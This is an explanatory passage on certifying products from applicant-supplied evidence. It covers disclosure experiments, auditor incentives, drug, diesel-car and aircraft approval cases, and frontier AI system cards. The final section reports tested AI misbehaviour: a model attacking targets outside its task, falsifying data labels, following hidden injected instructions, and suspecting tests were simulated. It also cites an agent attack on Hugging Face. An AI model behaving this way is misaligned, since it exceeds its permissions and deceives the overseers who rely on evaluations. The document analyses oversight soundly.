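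Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, gave receivers far more feedback than an agency could expect. The 414 students in the experiment played a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. A yellow urn had these shares in reverse, so an A suggested red and a D suggested yellow.

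The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver a limited number of those balls. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher this probability was, while the receiver did best by giving an honest estimate. Each student played 30 rounds, with a new random partner each round. After each round, both players saw the urn's colour and every ball the sender had drawn. Farina and colleagues analysed the last 15 rounds, when players had some experience.

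In the version closest to the classic theory, the sender drew one ball and either showed it or hid it. Senders hid it 34% of the time. The theory allows up to 22%, because hiding a D is no worse for the sender than showing it. Receivers overestimated the probability of a red urn by about 10 percentage points on average when the sender hid the ball, and by 5 when the sender showed it.

An error of 10 points matters most when applicants' average quality is near the approval bar. In the earlier example with a bar of 0.5, the certifier rejected 750 silent applicants, whose average quality was 0.417. If it overrated them by 10 points, it would approve them all, including 250 whose makers held evidence that they fell short. With a bar of 0.8, the same error would not change its decision.

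### Files that contain only the best results

A high bar protects less well against an applicant that submits plenty of carefully picked evidence. In other versions of the urn game, the sender drew 10 or 50 balls and could show only one or three. Receivers knew these numbers, so they had enough information to allow for the selection.

Suppose the sender shows one A. If it was the only ball drawn, the probability of a red urn is 82%. If the sender picked it as the best of 10, the probability is 60%, because a yellow urn produces at least one A in 65% of 10-ball draws. If the sender picked it from 50, the A is almost uninformative and the probability is 50%. Receivers' average guess was correct in the first case, at 82%, but fell only to 64% with 50 balls.

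The table gives the results for all six versions. The last two columns show how closely the receivers' guesses followed the urn's true colour, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The "ideal" receiver knows how senders in that version actually behaved and makes the best use of what they show.

| Balls drawn | Balls the sender may show | Share of allowed balls shown | Receivers overestimate by | Ideal receiver | Actual receivers |
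|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 7 points | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 12 points | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 10 points | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 5 points | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 5 points | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 12 points | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Receivers made errors of roughly the same size about hidden evidence and selected evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common. When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they almost never left a space empty. A certifier that looks only for gaps in an application would therefore miss the bigger problem.

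Asking for more evidence helped when the sender's supply was limited. With 10 balls drawn, increasing the number shown from one to three raised the receivers' score from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls drawn, it had no clear effect, since most senders could find three good balls in either urn. Requiring senders to fill every space would also do little when the supply is large, because they already fill them. Farina and colleagues simulated such a rule for the one-ball game, where senders often hid evidence. The receivers' score stayed at 0.32 if they read evidence as before, and rose to 0.34 if the rule made the evidence easier to read.

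One reason for this small gain is that, in every version, a minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often held them back when it was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to mislead. This made messages more informative than the theory predicts, especially with 50 balls. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". When senders drew 10 balls and could show three, they made up 9% of senders and earned 32 points a round, against 60 for the majority, a difference worth about 34 cents. A company that showed the same restraint could lose a licence, so a certifier should probably expect less restraint from applicants.

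An applicant can also be open about one property of its product and silent about another. The experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* raised the number of properties a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders then disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who disclosed only one. The receivers did not become more suspicious. A firm that learned this could publish a good result on one risk and stay silent about a second with little harm to its reputation.

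Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, work out how an institution could protect an audience that makes no correction for selection. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and that the experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Farina and colleagues support only the weaker claim that audiences are not sceptical enough. In their example, a fifth of all studies give a value of 9 and the rest give 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while an opponent shows only 4s. If each side fills half of the space, the audience sees an average of 6.5. If each study instead has its own fixed space that stays empty if the study is withheld, the 9s fill a fifth of one half and the 4s fill four fifths of the other, so the audience sees an average of 5.

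A certifier could use part of this idea by listing the planned tests in advance and leaving a blank for each missing result. The full correction requires an opponent with its own evidence, and few licensing cases have such an opponent.

The urn game differs from licensing in two ways, one that helps the agency and one that may hurt it. Because partners changed every round, no receiver could learn that a particular sender always picked its best results, and no sender had a reputation to protect. An agency that deals with the same few companies for years can compare each company's past claims with what happened later, and it can ask for the raw data. But receivers in the game always knew how many balls the sender had drawn, while an agency may not know how many tests a company ran.

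### AI systems of hidden quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose between AI systems when they can't see which ones are good. "Lemons" is the economists' term for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones. The 330 participants, recruited online, made 30 decisions across three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.

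A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants had to work out the number from experience. Erlei and colleagues set up three levels of disclosure:

- No disclosure: participants saw only the systems' names.
- Partial disclosure: they also saw an accuracy score from outside testing. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons.
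- Full disclosure: they also saw a score for the quality of the training data, which exposed the remaining lemons. Only one group, with nine lemons, had this information.

The accuracy score works like a test that passes every good system and catches two thirds of the lemons. Its value depends on how many of the systems are lemons. The table shows how often a participant would pick a lemon when choosing at random and when choosing only among high-scoring systems. The last column gives the measured gain in earnings from the score over ten decisions, in which a participant could earn at most 300 coins.

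| Lemons among ten systems | Lemons picked at random | Lemons among high scorers | Gain from seeing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 13% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |

Participants who saw the score used AI about as often as those who saw only names, but they earned more because they chose better systems. The score almost made up for an increase from three lemons to six, but it helped little when there were nine.

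Everyone in the group with full disclosure could identify the one system that was right 90% of the time, and hardly anyone could expect to match it alone. Participants still delegated only 58% of their decisions to it, which cost them an average of 147 coins, nearly a fifth of what they would have earned by always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. A certifier that approves only good systems therefore cannot assume that people will rely on those systems when they should.

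The results also suggest that feedback may not reliably correct poor judgement. Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, yet their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved. They overestimated the number when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. As a result, they used AI too little in good markets and too much in bad ones. An agency that decides on a handful of frontier models a year has far fewer results to learn from, though its staff can study each one much more closely.

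These participants were laypeople choosing for themselves, with about 10 cents at stake in each choice. The researchers decided what each system disclosed, so the experiment measured how people read disclosures, not whether developers would make them. It also tested only ordinary errors that users can see at once. A dangerous capability might never show up in a user's own results, and then users would not learn even as slowly as these participants did.

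### Certifiers paid by the firms they certify

All the receivers in these experiments earned more by judging accurately, but a private certifier funded by fees may earn more by revealing little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) studies a certifier that can find out a seller's quality and chooses in advance how much to tell buyers. In a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

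For example, suppose goods are worth nothing to their sellers and between 0 and 1 to buyers, with all values equally likely. Buyers assume that a good without a certificate is worthless. A good certified only as worth more than nothing then sells for the average value, 0.5, and the certifier can charge every seller almost that much. If the certifier published exact values instead, no seller would pay a fee higher than the good's value. At least half of the sellers would decline a fee of 0.5, and the certifier could earn at most 0.25 per seller on average at any fee, half of what it earns from the minimal certificate.

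*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) adds that bribery does not change this result, since nobody would bribe a certifier whose certificate reveals nothing. The result does change if producers have to invest in quality, because they have no reason to invest unless the certificate rewards it. In licensing, where safety work is expensive, a certificate that reveals almost nothing would remove one of the main incentives to do it.

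A government can set the standard itself and ask private certifiers only to measure against it. The Indian state of Gujarat did this for industrial pollution, with auditors whom the plants chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% actually did.

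Even if every plant the auditors reported was a real offender, they caught at most 7 of every 59 offenders, a detection rate of 12%. A clean report therefore raised the chance that a plant met the particulate limit only from 41% to at most 44%. Under the previous section's rule for random audits, even with a fine worth nine times the gain from breaking the rules, the regulator would have to audit at least 84% of plants to deter offenders, compared with 13% at the earlier detection rate of 75%.

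Duflo and colleagues then ran a two-year trial of a different arrangement. They divided plants at random between the existing system and a reformed one, so that any later difference between the groups would come from the reform and not from the kind of plant that chose it. The reform had three main parts:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors. The trial assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, so a plant could not reward a lenient report or withhold payment for a harsh one.
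- Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These back-checks gave the organisers a way to catch false reports.

Auditors in the reformed system reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants also cut their emissions. This reduction matters more for public health than the better reporting, and it suggests that plants had polluted partly because they could count on a favourable report.

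This is stronger evidence for policy than any of the laboratory games, because working auditors and real factories had their income at stake. But the experiment tested the three changes together, so a government cannot learn from it which of them it could leave out. Central payment removes the reward for leniency, but an auditor who expects no checks could still save effort by inventing a plausible figure. Back-checks address that problem, but they might achieve less if the auditor still depended on the plant for next year's contract.

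The package also relied on conditions that may not hold for frontier AI. Inspectors can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a numerical limit. If two teams test an AI model and get different results, one may have been better at elicitation, so a disagreement does not prove that anyone lied. Random assignment also needs many plants and a pool of about equally able auditors. With three or four qualified assessors and a few developers, each assessor would assess the same developers repeatedly, whoever made the assignments.

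Having few clients also makes an auditor more dependent on each one. An auditor with 50 equal clients loses 2% of its income when one leaves, while an auditor with four loses 25%. This strengthens the case for central payment where AI developers would otherwise pay their own auditors. Central payment does not address other ways a developer might influence an auditor, such as future jobs for its staff or early access to models. The Gujarat trial compared ways of hiring private auditors, so it does not show how a public agency's own experts would behave after years of dealing with the same companies.

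## The record of drug, vehicle and aircraft approval

In Gujarat, an inspector could measure a chimney's emissions again after the auditor had left. US regulators of medicines, cars and aircraft also rely largely on evidence from the applicant, but they differ in how much of it they can check. Drug companies run their own trials, and the FDA reanalyses the data. Carmakers test their own cars in a laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can repeat the test. Boeing's employees do some of the certification work on its aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

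### Antidepressants: what the FDA knew and doctors did not

A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in support of a new drug, and the exact methods it will use to analyse the results. It later submits the results and raw data. The company therefore cannot show the FDA only its best trials or switch to a more flattering outcome afterwards, though for many years it could do both in medical journals.

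*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published literature. The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
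| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published article would have found that 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA had judged only 51% to be positive. The articles also exaggerated the effect of all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. The average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files.

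In the 11 trials that journals wrongly presented as positive, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the outcome the company had chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that outcome out, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result. Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had failed to submit unfavourable results and how often journals had rejected them.

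*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds newer drugs, for a total of 105 trials. The FDA judged 52 of them negative or questionable. Of these, 27 never appeared in a journal, 10 appeared as positive, and 5 had abstracts that called the treatment effective. A reader could easily recognise only the remaining 10 as failures.

The FDA had all the results and still approved the drugs. This is understandable, because a trial of an effective drug can easily fail. The older trials had a median of about 150 patients. If half the patients in a trial of that size take a drug with a true effect size of 0.31, the trial has only about a 50% chance of a statistically significant result. An agency that rejected drugs after one failed trial would reject about half of all drugs this effective.

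The FDA has usually asked for two positive trials instead. If a drug has an even chance of a positive result in each trial, a company has a 25% chance of getting at least two positive results from two trials and an 89% chance from six. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of a positive result in each trial, so its chance of getting at least two is 0.9% with six trials and 9% with 20. To interpret two positive results, the FDA therefore needs to know how many trials the company ran, just as the certifier in the earlier example needed to know how often an applicant had repeated its test.

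Outsiders have had a harder time seeing the whole record. For *Selective Publication*, Turner's team had to rely on hard copies of the FDA's reviews of the eight older drugs, which they got from colleagues who had obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. Even those releases could be incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the FDA's public disclosure on six drugs omitted the average improvement in nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit.

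Complete trial data can also miss rare harms that only wider use is likely to reveal. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that it will seriously harm none of the 1,000 patients who take it in trials.

### Registering trials before the results are known

A public register gives doctors and researchers part of what the FDA already has, which is a list of trials drawn up before anyone knows their results. If a trial on the list has no published results, readers can see that and ask why.

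The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004, a group of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. A 2007 law then made registration compulsory for many trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that sponsors must now register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and submit summary results within 12 months of its primary completion date.

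A 2022 follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, by a slightly different count from the 2008 article's. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones.

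Registration probably contributed to this improvement, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of lawsuits and bad publicity, which had also put pressure on companies. Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved substantially without the new rules. The sample is also small, and two of the four drugs accounted for all the misreported trials.

Many sponsors still do not comply. The FDA (2026) reports that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the reporting requirement have no results on the register. On March 30, 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The law also covers only some research. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the 500,000 studies on the register in July 2024 fell outside the law, including early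 safety trials and observational studies.

The FDA can fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. Trial results one year overdue could therefore cost a sponsor $3.65 million. But Turner and colleagues found in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, and in its 2026 reminders the FDA asked for voluntary compliance.

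The same agency thus gets full data for approval decisions but patchy data for the public register. A company risks its approval if it leaves a trial out of its application, but has so far risked very little by leaving results off the register. The comparison is imperfect because the register also covers universities and other sponsors that may never apply for approval. Still, it suggests that a disclosure rule works better when approval depends on compliance.

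### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Carmakers in the United States certify to the EPA that their cars meet emission limits, and they cannot sell a car without the agency's certificate. The main test is a fixed driving cycle, run on rollers in a laboratory and based on a 1970s route through Los Angeles. Every manufacturer knows the cycle in advance.

According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to asthma attacks and other respiratory illness.

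The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. It expected the cars to be clean and wanted to show European legislators that diesels could meet strict US limits. The team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the standard test in a state laboratory (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*).

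| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route | Not tested |

Road driving is harder on a car than a laboratory cycle, so some difference was expected. But the BMW met the limit on most of the same routes, which suggests that harder driving could not explain the whole gap. Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and drew no conclusions about others, and their measurements could not show that Volkswagen had cheated.

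It took the regulators more than two years after the road tests to establish that. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but the road tests had given the EPA and the California Air Resources Board grounds for suspicion, and they kept investigating. They also made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions, which gave Volkswagen a reason to answer. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained the software.

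*The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the university's contract was worth only $69,387. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of separate settlements over the cars. The test that exposed the problem was cheap, but the EPA's routine certification did not include it.

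The earlier formula for random audits shows why more frequent testing would not have helped. If a product can recognise a test, that test's detection rate is zero, so the regulator could run the laboratory test on every car without deterring anyone. Applicants risk being caught only when the regulator uses a kind of test they do not expect.

Even a large penalty may not deter a firm that thinks such a test unlikely. Volkswagen's criminal and civil penalties came to about $7,300 per car. If cheating had been worth $500 per car (an invented figure), the company would have expected to profit as long as it put the chance of discovery below about 6%. It also had reason to expect a much smaller penalty. Carder and colleagues note that it had settled an EPA lawsuit over similar devices in 1974 for $120,000.

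The EPA added screening for such software a week after it accused Volkswagen. Carder and colleagues suggested further changes, including surprise driving cycles and tests on the road. In *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder report later tests by the same laboratory. Some Jeep diesels emitted 4 to 8 times the limit in urban and rural driving, and Ram 1500 diesels reached about 25 times the limit on the highway. These figures show that passing the laboratory test was weak evidence of low emissions for other makers too, though they do not on their own prove deliberate cheating.

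### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending an aircraft certificate it had first issued in 1967. It had delegated many of the certification tasks to Boeing employees. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all this work in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

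*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff, 2020) blamed the aircraft's two crashes on faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and very poor oversight by the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test but did not report it, and the result never reached the FAA.

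The Department of Transportation inspector general's timeline of the certification (2020) shows another gap. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016 but did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers, who needed to know, did not.

In disclosure theory, a certifier treats silence as a bad sign because it knows what the applicant could have shown. The FAA's engineers did not know that the simulator result existed or that MCAS had changed, so they had no reason to think anything was missing. An applicant can therefore stay silent without raising suspicion if it keeps the certifier from learning that a question matters.

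Delegation could in principle solve this problem, because certifier's representatives who work inside the company can see what outsiders cannot. But at Boeing, those representatives depended on the applicant for their pay and careers, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict among the committee's five main findings, along with production pressure from Boeing's competition with Airbus.

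The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the House report. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules, and an expert panel appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's certification system was effective. The House staff did not dispute that the aircraft complied, but argued that the rules were inadequate if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

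Evidence from early use did not prevent the second crash. On the day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening, and the crew cut power to the system that MCAS was controlling. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention this step, so the next crew did not know what had worked. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded them only after the second crash.

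### Comparing the three regimes

| | Drugs | Diesel cars | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier's own check | Reanalyses data from registered trials | Can repeat the laboratory test | Reviews the work it has not delegated |
| Cost of an independent test | High, since each trial needs many patients | Low, at about $70,000 for road tests of three cars | High, since it needs specialists in every system |
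| Predictability | The company designs the trial but cannot control its result | Known in full, and the software could detect it | Boeing knew the FAA's assumptions and helped apply them |
| Penalty for withholding | Risk to the approval, but few consequences for leaving results off the public register | $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties | Grounding, and billions of dollars in losses |
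| Later discovery | By researchers, from the FDA's own files | By outside researchers, about five years after sales began | Through a crash, 17 months after entering service |

Drug trials are also predictable, since the company chooses the method. This does much less harm than it did with Volkswagen, because a drug's effect on patients does not depend on whether the FDA will read the trial. A certifier can therefore reasonably publish a test in advance if the applicant cannot make the product behave differently during it. Otherwise, the certifier also needs checks that the product cannot detect.

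Volkswagen and Boeing both lost billions, but the prospect of such losses had not prevented either failure. A penalty deters only firms that expect to be caught, and it has even less effect on managers who believe their product is safe. Boeing's engineers seem to have assumed that pilots would cope with an MCAS fault. To catch honest mistakes of this kind, the certifier needs someone independent to question the assumption before approval.

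The regimes also differ in how easily a problem can be found after approval. Anyone with portable instruments could have caught Volkswagen at any time, so the discovery came late because nobody looked. The aircraft's fault was rare and depended on a broken sensor, so ordinary flights gave little warning. A certifier can therefore rely more on checks after approval for problems like Volkswagen's than for problems like the aircraft's.

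### Sound approvals, delay and wrongful refusal

These cases are well known because something went wrong. Investigators spent 18 months on the 737 MAX and collected about 600,000 pages of records, but nobody investigates an aircraft this way if it flies safely for 30 years. The cases therefore show how approval can fail but are almost no help in estimating how often it does. The antidepressant study is less selective, since it covers every relevant trial the FDA had for its 12 drugs. But it includes only drugs that the FDA approved, and Turner and colleagues note that studies of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety found less reporting bias.

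Correct refusals are even harder to observe, because people rarely learn what the product would have done. Thalidomide is an exception because other countries allowed the sedative, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children there. In the United States, an FDA reviewer kept asking for better safety data in 1960 and 1961, and the agency did not approve the drug at the time. Without the evidence from abroad, her caution would have looked like needless delay.

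Delaying a good product also harms people, and these victims are hard to identify. Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards, and argued that patients lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. How much of the fall the law caused is disputed, partly because drug innovation was also slowing in other countries.

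Later evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. On these figures, the earlier delays had done more harm than the additional mistakes.

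Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a fixed deadline may push the agency to decide before it has finished its review, whereas extra reviewers can shorten the review without weakening it.

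The right balance also depends on the product, as the formula for the approval bar implies. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from refusing an effective one. The conventional standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, they calculated that a chance of about 25% would do the least harm overall. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was below 2%. By their calculation, the conventional standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

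## What frontier AI developers disclose

Outsiders judging a frontier AI model mostly see what its developer decides to publish. Some laws now require developers to publish certain safety documents, but the developer still chooses most of the tests and writes the summary. The FDA, by contrast, knows which trials a drug company has registered and can reanalyse the raw data.

A reader usually gets four kinds of document:

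- A system card is a developer's report on a model at its release. It covers tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work.
- A risk report argues how much danger a model poses overall. It can arrive later than the card. On February 10, 2026, the developer Anthropic added links to a separate report on sabotage risk to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public.
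- A benchmark table compares the model's test scores with those of other models, usually in the launch announcement.
- An incident report explains something that went wrong, such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Claims that outsiders can check

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It made its claims about the model mainly in a launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and a much longer document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anyone with the right training can check some of these claims, but for others readers have to rely entirely on OpenAI's word.

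| OpenAI's claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Astra helped prove two new results about gaps between prime numbers | Any mathematician in the field, from the published proofs |
| Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games | ARC Prize, the organisation that holds the non-public games |
| Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks | Someone with access to Astra without its safeguards |
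| Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system | OpenAI, and in part the software's maintainers, who received the flaws |
| Astra misbehaved seriously about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, in a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks | OpenAI |

The proofs are hard evidence in the strict sense, because a false proof would fail when a mathematician checked it. But they don't show how many other problems Astra failed to solve.

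Dangerous capabilities are harder to check, partly because released models have safeguards. OpenAI ran ExploitBench with the safeguards off, but the released version refuses to write the attacks the benchmark requires, so an outsider with an ordinary account cannot repeat the test. OpenAI also tested for the most severe biological capabilities using a version of the model that does not refuse requests. A certifier would need the same access to repeat these tests.

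The notes to a benchmark table can also change how its scores should be read. OpenAI discloses that each score in its launch table is the highest at any level of reasoning effort, which is a form of best-of-*n* reporting. On a version of ExploitBench with recent software flaws, the table shows Astra at 39% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, a limit on the number of turns lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Using the higher score reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to about threefold.

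### System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out two days before the Astra card. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also restricts Astra differently for different users. A certifier reading either card therefore has to find out which version each result describes.

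Anthropic and OpenAI report on overlapping risk areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. OpenAI rates Astra's biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and reports separately on misalignment.

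Both companies also rely on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. OpenAI did not run its tests for the most severe biological capabilities on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on easier biological tests. These comparisons save effort, but if the assessment of the earlier model was wrong, the mistake carries over to the later one.

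Anthropic and OpenAI both publish dated corrections. Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the Opus 4.8 card, a correction that matters because the budget affects how much work a model can do on a test. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after finding a misconfigured test. Six days after the launch, it also added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and removed a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". A certifier can learn from the change log that the chart was removed, but would need a saved copy to see what was in it.

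Cards vary in how much detail they give. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that earlier model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. The complaint applies less to the Astra card, which is long and includes many unflattering results.

### What OpenAI withheld and what outsiders confirmed

OpenAI left several things out of the Astra card and explained most of the omissions:

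- It did not name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because some systems may still have the flaws.
- It kept its biological attack scenarios private because they could help attackers, but showed them to selected outside experts.
- It published only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report, which its leaders used when they decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

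OpenAI did not name four private firms that looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and it gave no reason. It described Astra's training data only in general terms.

Several outside organisations tested the model before release.

| Tester | Main finding | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | In simulated hacking tests, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly barred internet access | Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated |
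| Apollo Research | Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing lasted three days, and Apollo considers the low rate weak evidence |
| SecureBio | Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol | They also blocked more harmless requests, 4.7% against 1% |
| Irregular | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol | No attack succeeded against a fully hardened target |
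| Gray Swan | Hidden instructions misled Astra at least once in 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios, against 27.0% for Sol | The test used a fixed collection of attacks |
| Four unnamed firms | They found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria | Readers cannot ask the firms what they tried |

These findings all come from OpenAI's card, so readers depend on OpenAI's account unless a tester publishes its own.

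The card's most alarming claim has the least outside support. OpenAI reports that Astra, with almost no human guidance, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, since OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 sub-agents and the browser attack took 41 hours in total. OpenAI also has some reason not to exaggerate such a result, because it brings stricter controls under the company's own rules. But OpenAI also advertises to security teams that Astra is good at finding flaws, so reporting the result is not entirely against its interest.

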